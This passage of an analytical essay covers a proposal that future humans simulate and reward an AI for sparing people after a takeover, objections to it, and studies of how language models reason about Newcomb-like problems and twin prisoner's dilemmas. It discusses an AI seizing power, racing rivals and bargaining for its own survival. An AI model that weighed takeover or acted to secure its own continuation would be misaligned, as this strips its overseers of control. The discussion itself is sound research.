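A CDT agent can accept this argument because, if the AI is in a simulation, sparing people causes the simulators to reward it. The AI knows that it exists, is uncertain only about where it is, and does not try to influence how it came to exist. In Newcomb's problem, a selfish simulation has no such reason if the predictor switches it off once it has chosen, but Matolcsi's simulators reward the simulated AI itself.

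The AI might lose more than one planet by sparing people. If it could launch spacecraft sooner by turning the whole Earth into a factory, sparing them would delay it. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory first, Matolcsi estimates the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks people could easily offer one part in ten million, which is again at least ten times what the AI would lose.

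Matolcsi would reduce the reward of ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it permanently left some people alive and free. He accepts that this incentive is weak for an AI racing its rivals, because such an AI would readily give up a few planets for a better chance of winning the whole universe.

### Whether the AI would believe it

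The proposal fails if the AI can tell a simulation from reality. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this objection. Simulating an agent convincingly might be impossible in principle, for example because simulations can't be conscious and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. Or it might be impossible in practice, because a capable agent could always expose the simulation with a randomly chosen experiment. Matolcsi responds to the practical version by pointing out that the simulators could interfere with the AI's sensors, and even with its thinking. The AI also can't know how much computing power exists outside its world, where the laws of physics might be different. These are good reasons for a young AI to remain unsure whether it is in a simulation, and the calculation requires only that uncertainty.

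Soares also objects that, although an AI may well give some weight to being in a simulation, it has no particular reason to expect its simulators to reward it for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that the AI would ask who might want to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that the descendants of a successful humanity are an obvious candidate. He published his proposal partly so that an AI might read it and learn that some people would want to carry it out.

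Other simulators might want something else. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* observes that choices made on Earth could shape the future of a whole universe, and that simulating the people who make them would take fairly few resources. Anyone outside who wanted to influence those choices, whatever their aims, would therefore have a motive to run simulations. If the AI could think of many such groups with conflicting wishes, it might ignore them all. Matolcsi accepts that this could happen but doubts that many of the alternatives would seem as likely as a successful humanity.

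The AI might itself be one of those other simulators. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, suggests that an AI that has taken over could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self. Suppose that humans have a 1% chance of winning and would then run a million simulations. If the AI would run ten million when it wins, its younger self could be about 99.9% confident that it wasn't in one of the humans' simulations. The AI would easily have enough computing power, since these simulations wouldn't need much detail.

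Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes relatively few resources, and that the AI would also have to offer more than the humans do. The earlier calculation supports him. A simulation that gives the young AI nothing, whatever it does, lowers its probabilities of being in a human simulation and in the real world by the same factor, so complying is still better. To change the result, the AI's simulations would have to reward disobedience. An AI that values each planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, whereas some humans would give up ten to save the Earth. But an AI that considered only the probabilities, and not what it would gain or lose in each case, could still be swayed by Bushnaq's simulations.

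### How many worlds the winners would have to pay for

Soares's main objection is that humanity may succeed too rarely for the winners to pay for all the losers. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that succeed, and let N be the number of simulations that each of them runs. An AI that values each planet equally, and judges where it is by how common each situation is, should comply when

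N × 10 > (1 − f) / f.

The left side is the total number of planets a successful civilisation would give up, and the right side is the number of failures for each success.

| Fraction that succeeds | Planets each winner must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 99 |
| one in a million | about 1,000,000 |
| one in 2⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² |

Even a million planets is a trivial part of a galaxy. Soares imagines that humanity is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. He chose a figure like that because, by his estimate, the winners at those odds couldn't buy the losers a single star with everything they had. He grants that someone could reasonably put the chance of success at 20%, but this wouldn't mean that 20% of the possible futures from here go well. Our uncertainty may be about how hard the problem is, which would be the same in nearly all of those futures, so the outcome could already be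 settled without anyone knowing which way.

Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and asks why they should be counted from today. A civilisation that diverged from ours two hundred years ago could run the simulations just as well, if it was similar enough for his proposal to be evidence of what its members would do. Soares answers that including more distant civilisations adds losers as well as winners. The winners who resemble us most closely are very rare, and more distant ones have many other doomed civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of winners to losers matters. He is right about the formula, so the remaining disagreement is about f, which depends on how difficult it is for civilisations in general, including ours, to build a trustworthy AI.

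The formula depends only on the total payment, so a million simulations that give ten planets each have the same effect as one that gives ten million. Soares concludes that the number of simulations makes no difference and that the proposal is really an acausal trade between worlds. Matolcsi largely agrees with this criticism for an AI that maximises expected utility and accepts such trades, but he wants many simulations in case the first AI to take over doesn't think like that. It might be a CDT agent, or one that takes the simulators into account only if it is probably in a simulation.

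Simulations also help with a problem Soares sees in acausal trade. The winners would have to guess what an AI in another world wants, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's version they don't have to guess, because they give the planets to an AI they have simulated, which can use them as it likes.

### Whether the winners would pay

The AI's reasoning can be causal, but the humans can't justify rewarding it on causal grounds. By the time a civilisation can run the simulations, its own AI has already turned out well, and rewarding a simulated AI won't cause any other AI to spare anyone. The humans are then in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker after he has reached the city, and a selfish CDT agent among them would keep the planets.

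Wei Dai sees no way for people today to bind people in the distant future, and says the argument loses much of its force if we don't know whether those people will go through with the proposal. Another commenter thinks that people shouldn't commit themselves even if they can, because acausal trade could be dangerous. This commenter would have them promise only to think carefully about the proposal once they are safe.

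Matolcsi worries that he might then decide not to pay. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and would gladly give up a few planets to prevent it. A million years after a happy outcome, he might feel no such urgency and prefer to fill the planets with flourishing people. He therefore wants his present self to insist that his future self should pay. Wei Dai compares this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replies that the adult would probably keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of his fortune.

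Wei Dai isn't convinced, because he thinks such a fraction would matter more to people in the future. Extra money does little for a rich person today, partly because they run out of ways to use it, but someone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could make full use of every additional planet. Soares likewise guesses that the winners might get more than twice as much out of one large universe as out of two small ones, and so might not want to trade.

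Wei Dai's objection is a problem only if everyone comes to think this way. Matolcsi's proposal needs a small number of people who control some resources and still care about saving the Earth in worlds that failed. If only a fraction w of the successful civilisations contain anyone willing to give up planets for this, f in the denominator of the formula becomes f × w. With f at 20% and w at 1%, each of those civilisations must offer more than 400 planets instead of 4. The objection therefore greatly increases the number of planets required, but it defeats the proposal only if w is extremely small. The AI also has to estimate w, and a forum post is weak evidence of what people will do with planets they don't yet have.

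Matolcsi insists that his proposal contains no threats. He would let a disobedient AI that wants paperclips live on a computer, and he rejects punishing simulated AIs as immoral. But for an AI that mainly wants to survive, he suggests that the simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human aims, give it a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and give it at most 25% if it does neither. Whether this last policy is a threat depends on what it is compared with. Being switched off is worse for the AI than being left alone, but the simulators would never have created it without some hope of influencing it, and a short existence may be better than none.

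The simulations could also wrong the people in them, who would live through an AI's seizure of power. Matolcsi would prefer to replace them with unconscious imitations or with willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could detect the substitution, he would instead give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

### Putting oneself in a simulation

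Matolcsi's AI doesn't try to influence whether it is in a simulation. Paul Almond wrote an essay titled *Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?*, which Reducing Suffering lists among links to archived copies of his website. An EDT agent can make a case for answering yes, and Almond also wrote in defence of EDT.

Suppose a dying woman can arrange for computers to run 99 simulations of her life up to this moment, and to give each simulated woman many more years. Each simulated woman will face the same decision and believe she is the original. If women like her decide to run the simulations, 99 out of every 100 who face the decision are simulated, whereas none are if they decide against it. Deciding to run the simulations is therefore evidence that she is simulated herself and has many years to live, so if she follows EDT and wants to live, she will run them.

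A causal theorist will object that she is already either the original or a simulation. If she is the original, she will spend her money on other people's extra years and then die. If she is a simulation, someone has already paid for hers. Her choice affects how many women like her are simulated, but it can't change whether she is one of them. An FDT agent would notice that a simulated woman exists only because her own procedure ran earlier, in the original, and answered "yes", as in Schwarz's case of the father and child. This gives her a reason to say yes if she values having existed, or if she sets aside the question of which woman she is.

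*Back to the Future* proposes using the same device to help other people, including those who suffered in the past. It assumes that a copy of a person is as much that person as the original. If someone now made many copies of the moment after a person's agony, each beginning with relief, then that person in the past should have expected to find herself in one of them. Even if this is right, the copies would only add better continuations, and the agony and whatever followed it in the original life would still have happened.

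The evidence may also be weaker than the dying woman supposes. The simulated women in her case make the same decision for the same reasons, but simulations that people might actually run would seldom match their own situation so closely. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) argues that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but rejects the common view that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make this more likely. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper describes someone who finds a laboratory running billions of simulations. Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene think this person should conclude that they are probably simulated too, but according to the summary this is unclear. If nobody inside those simulations ever finds such a laboratory, then a person who finds one is not in any of them.

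Running simulations could be evidence of living outside one. Bostrom points out that simulating a civilisation takes far more computing power once that civilisation starts running simulations of its own. The simulators might prevent this, in which case most simulated civilisations would never run any. A civilisation that succeeded in running many simulations would then have reason to think that nobody was simulating it. An EDT agent that hoped to be in a simulation would therefore do better not to run them.

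## How do present AI systems reason about these problems?

The makers of an AI system could rely on these arguments only if they knew how it chose. A system that followed CDT would keep everything once they had released it, but one that chose between policies might honor its side of a bargain. In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots, reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause.

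The dataset separates capability from attitude. Capability questions have correct answers, so a model that thinks CDT is wrong can still score well by knowing that a CDT agent takes both boxes. Attitude questions ask what the model itself favours. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a survey of models from early 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better capability scores were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. So were models that did better on general tests of ability. Anthropic has since found the same trend in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

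### What DTBench measures

DTBench, a larger benchmark from the same line of work, has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test capability and 130 test attitudes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions. A second expert checked every answer, so the benchmark's makers think a perfect or near-perfect score is possible.

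The best models have nearly reached a perfect score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, missing about eight. The index excludes the attitude questions because they have no objectively correct answers.

Epoch AI's main chart also omits the share of evidential answers. Emery Cooper, who helped build the benchmark, counts 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and another 16 that she calls confounded because they are also about something else. If these are the only exceptions among the 130 questions, the model fully agreed with EDT on the other 97, or about 75%.

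In one of the confounded questions, a programmer's AI assistant notices that her program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, although someone who prefers EDT could easily think the programmer doesn't need a warning.

An evidential answer doesn't necessarily show that a model favors EDT either, because FDT often gives the same answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. So the benchmark mostly shows whether a model rejects CDT. Only two of the 17 questions Cooper examined separate ordinary EDT from FDT and updateless EDT, yet that is the difference that matters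 most to an agent that already knows it exists.

### Answers to well-known puzzles

The survey from early 2026 put Newcomb's problem to four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported the same unanimous result in 2025, from tests with web search switched off.

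The models also agreed about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember any earlier waking. All seven gave the thirders' answer, that the probability of heads is one third. In the smoking lesion problem, Qwen declined to give a personal answer and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi was not very confident.

FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, and some of the models mentioned FDT by name. But an updateless CDT agent would make the same two choices. A twin prisoner's dilemma would distinguish these theories, but the survey didn't include one.

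The survey then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini lost much of its confidence. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time and calculated:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Grok got almost the same figures but still took one box. The survey suggests that Grok was being more principled and that the models that switched weren't reasoning from principle. I think this is a mistake, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. At 99%, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, so DeepSeek applied the theories correctly and Grok gave an answer that none of them supports. Claude also stayed with one box, but it compared $1,001 with $1,000, as if the predictor never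 made mistakes. If that were true, EDT and FDT would recommend one box.

This was an informal exploration. The prompt asked for "personal answers", two of the models ran in the surveyor's own accounts, and the reported confidence varied with small changes in wording.

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, is more systematic. It varies the story, payoffs and probabilities across 64 problems and collects 5,760 responses from 15 models, an average of six per model per problem. On average, 84.07% of the responses that express a preference support EDT.

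The models also scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of their preference for EDT might come from not understanding CDT. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5 answers nearly every capability question on DTBench correctly and still prefers FDT.

### What the models may have read

Models learn from human writing, so they may be repeating the opinions of the people who write most about these puzzles online. Professional philosophers are more divided than the models. In one survey of philosophers that *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites, two-boxing was the most popular answer, at about 39%. On LessWrong, where people developed many of the arguments for FDT, a 2013 survey of users found that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing.

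A model that agrees with LessWrong may only be repeating what it read, or it may have found an argument there and been right to accept it. The survey also suggests that people who rate models' answers during training may prefer one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative. Asking about famous puzzles can't separate these explanations, because a model will give the usual answer whether it memorised it or worked it out.

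Unfamiliar versions of these problems reveal more about how models reason. Cooper describes a DTBench question with the structure of the smoking lesion problem but a different story. In her view, both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, whereas Opus 4.5 had chosen smoking when the survey named the problem. These are different models, but we would expect this contrast if models can reproduce the standard answer better than they can apply the reasoning behind it.

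Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* reports that the philosopher Freeborn advises caution about calling such answers beliefs. A model may be playing a character that the prompt suggests, and may change its answer under pressure. Its answers still show what views it expresses in the kind of conversation most users have with it.

### Playing against a similar model

A model's stated view may also differ from what it does in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten choices in each condition. When the prompt contained nothing about similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

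Six of the nine models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, each reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which no standard theory predicts. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

The written reasoning helps to explain why models switch at different points. Some treat the similarity score as the probability, s, that the other player will do whatever they do. They then have to assume something about what the other player does otherwise. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If a player who doesn't match does the opposite, the two acts are worth:

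- cooperate: s × 1 − (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 1
- defect: (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − 2s

Cooperating is better when s is above 75%. But the models more often assumed that a player who doesn't match defects. Under that assumption, defecting is worth 0, and cooperating is better when s is above 50%.

Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the models' written reasoning. By its classification, the models mostly aimed at their own score and rarely showed concern for everyone's welfare, and at high similarity up to 96% of the reasoning resembled Hofstadter's superrationality. As far as written reasoning can show why a model acts, this suggests that the models cooperated for the sort of reason that EDT or FDT gives, rather than out of the concern for the other player that Schwarz recommends.

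However, some models responded to just the mention of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described how much the players differed instead of how similar they were.

The surveys found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but smaller models from the same companies defected against a player that the prompt described as 100% similar. A developer therefore couldn't safely infer how a model will act from the views it states. Giving the same model both the questions and the games would be more informative.

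### Training a model to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* did this before and after training the open model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), or training on scored outputs. The model was trained on 32 games against another instance of itself. In one game, two market stalls each either hold or slash their prices, with the same payoffs as in the example above.

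Training repeated these steps:

1. The program draws 16 answers to a game from the same model.
2. It grades each answer by the average number of points it would earn against each of the other 15.
3. It subtracts the group's average grade from each answer's grade.
4. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

The grades depend on how many of the 16 answers are to cooperate:

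| Answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | none defect | 1 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none cooperate | 0 | 0 |

In a mixed group, a defector always scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperator, because it faces nearly the same opponents and does better against each. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though the group average falls as defection spreads. Once every answer is to defect, the scores are all equal, so there is nothing left to reinforce. A group in which every answer is to cooperate doesn't change either, but it becomes mixed as soon as one answer is to defect.

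Some readers thought the method must be broken because it lowers the model's average score. Others replied that reinforcement learning theory predicts this result. The trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, but changing the model also changes its opponents, and the method doesn't account for that. It improves each answer while holding the others fixed, just as a CDT agent holds its twin's choice fixed.

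One reader extends this to Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor knows p. Let x be 1 if a particular answer takes one box and 0 if it takes both. The reward is 10p − x. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so p is the same for all of them, and answers that take one box score 1 point less than answers that take both. Training therefore makes one-box answers less likely, so p falls and the average reward falls with it.

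The same would happen with the programmer who starts only agents that will pay her. If training scores only the runs she has started, the model ends up with $1,000 more when it refuses to pay than when it pays, so it learns to refuse. The result would differ if training compared whole models. Another reader suggests making many slightly altered versions of a model and estimating how likely each is to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver rescues the versions that pay, so they score best. A developer who chose between finished models in this way could end up with one that pays, whereas comparing answers from a single model would teach it to refuse.

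### From games to philosophy

The most surprising result was that training on games changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, the model became 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters calculate that a net 32% or so of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched.

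Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls shows the change. At the first step of training, Kimi noted that defecting was better whatever the other stall did, but it held its price because it concluded that two identical models would make the same choice. By step 70, it still noted that the other vendor was the same model, but now concluded that both would see the advantage of slashing prices, and it slashed its own.

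The new view depended on how the experimenters asked about it. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational. Afterwards, it said so 18 times out of 20. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi answered "no" every time, before and after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

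The experimenters claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They used one model and designed the games to produce the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. A company can also reward a whole team for its joint result, which in the market game would favour holding prices.

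Some of the games are also less clear tests of CDT than the market stalls. In at least eleven of the 32, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. Each instance draws its answer separately, so they can choose differently even though they are the same model. If both cooperate with probability c, each expects

c² − c(1 − c) + 10c(1 − c) = 9c − 8c².

If two models each cooperate with probability c, their expected score is highest, at about 2.5 points each, when c is 9/16, while cooperating every time earns only 1. An EDT or FDT agent that could randomise would therefore defect almost half the time in these games. Training still went too far toward defection by these theories' standards, because two models that always defect get nothing.

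The result seems to conflict with the trend on DTBench, where more capable models have moved away from CDT. One of the benchmark's developers takes the trend as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the training that would push models towards CDT. Developers could use the attitude questions to see whether that changes. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a decision theory evaluation. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) uses DTBench to check for side effects of training models to avoid risk. That training is meant to make misaligned systems accept less in a bargain.

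### Putting a model in a creation case

None of these experiments and surveys is known to have put a model in a creation case. The published descriptions of DTBench mention predictions of a model's behaviour and encounters with copies, but not a model whose existence depended on a prediction. The survey covered standard puzzles, and the Kimi experiment used games between twins. Dhoot and colleagues come closest in one respect, because in one question they ask a model to imagine being an artificial agent whose creators offer it a choice between two gambles. But the creators don't say why they made the agent, and its choice has no bearing on whether they made it.

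A useful experiment would ask a model to pay its developers while varying only their reason for releasing it. In one version, the developers worked through the model's reasoning about this payment and would have released a different model if they had expected it to refuse. In another, they released it for its score on a coding test, knowing that high-scoring models usually pay. In a third, they chose it at random. In every version, the experimenters would tell the model that it is the released one and not a simulation, and would keep its cost and the developers' benefit the same.

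A CDT or EDT agent that cares only about its own money would refuse to pay in all three versions. An FDT agent that values existing enough would pay only when the developers had followed its reasoning. An updateless EDT agent might also pay when they had relied on the coding test. A model that pays even when the developers chose it at random may be grateful, generous or trained to please them, but its reason for paying doesn't depend on a prediction.

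Researchers could add a version of transparent Newcomb with the same amounts of money. If a model leaves the $1,000 in that version but refuses to pay its developers, its answers may reflect the view, held by some of HonoreDB's readers, that never existing isn't a loss. Researchers would also need to use unfamiliar stories and check that the model can correctly state what each theory recommends, since otherwise its answers might reflect memorization or confusion.

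Making the situation real would be harder. If the developers predicted the model's choice by running the model on the same message, they couldn't truthfully tell every run that it was the released one. A CDT agent that suspected it was the trial run would then have an ordinary reason to pay. The developers could avoid this by predicting the choice from the model's answers to other questions, but they would first have to find out how well those answers predict what it does.
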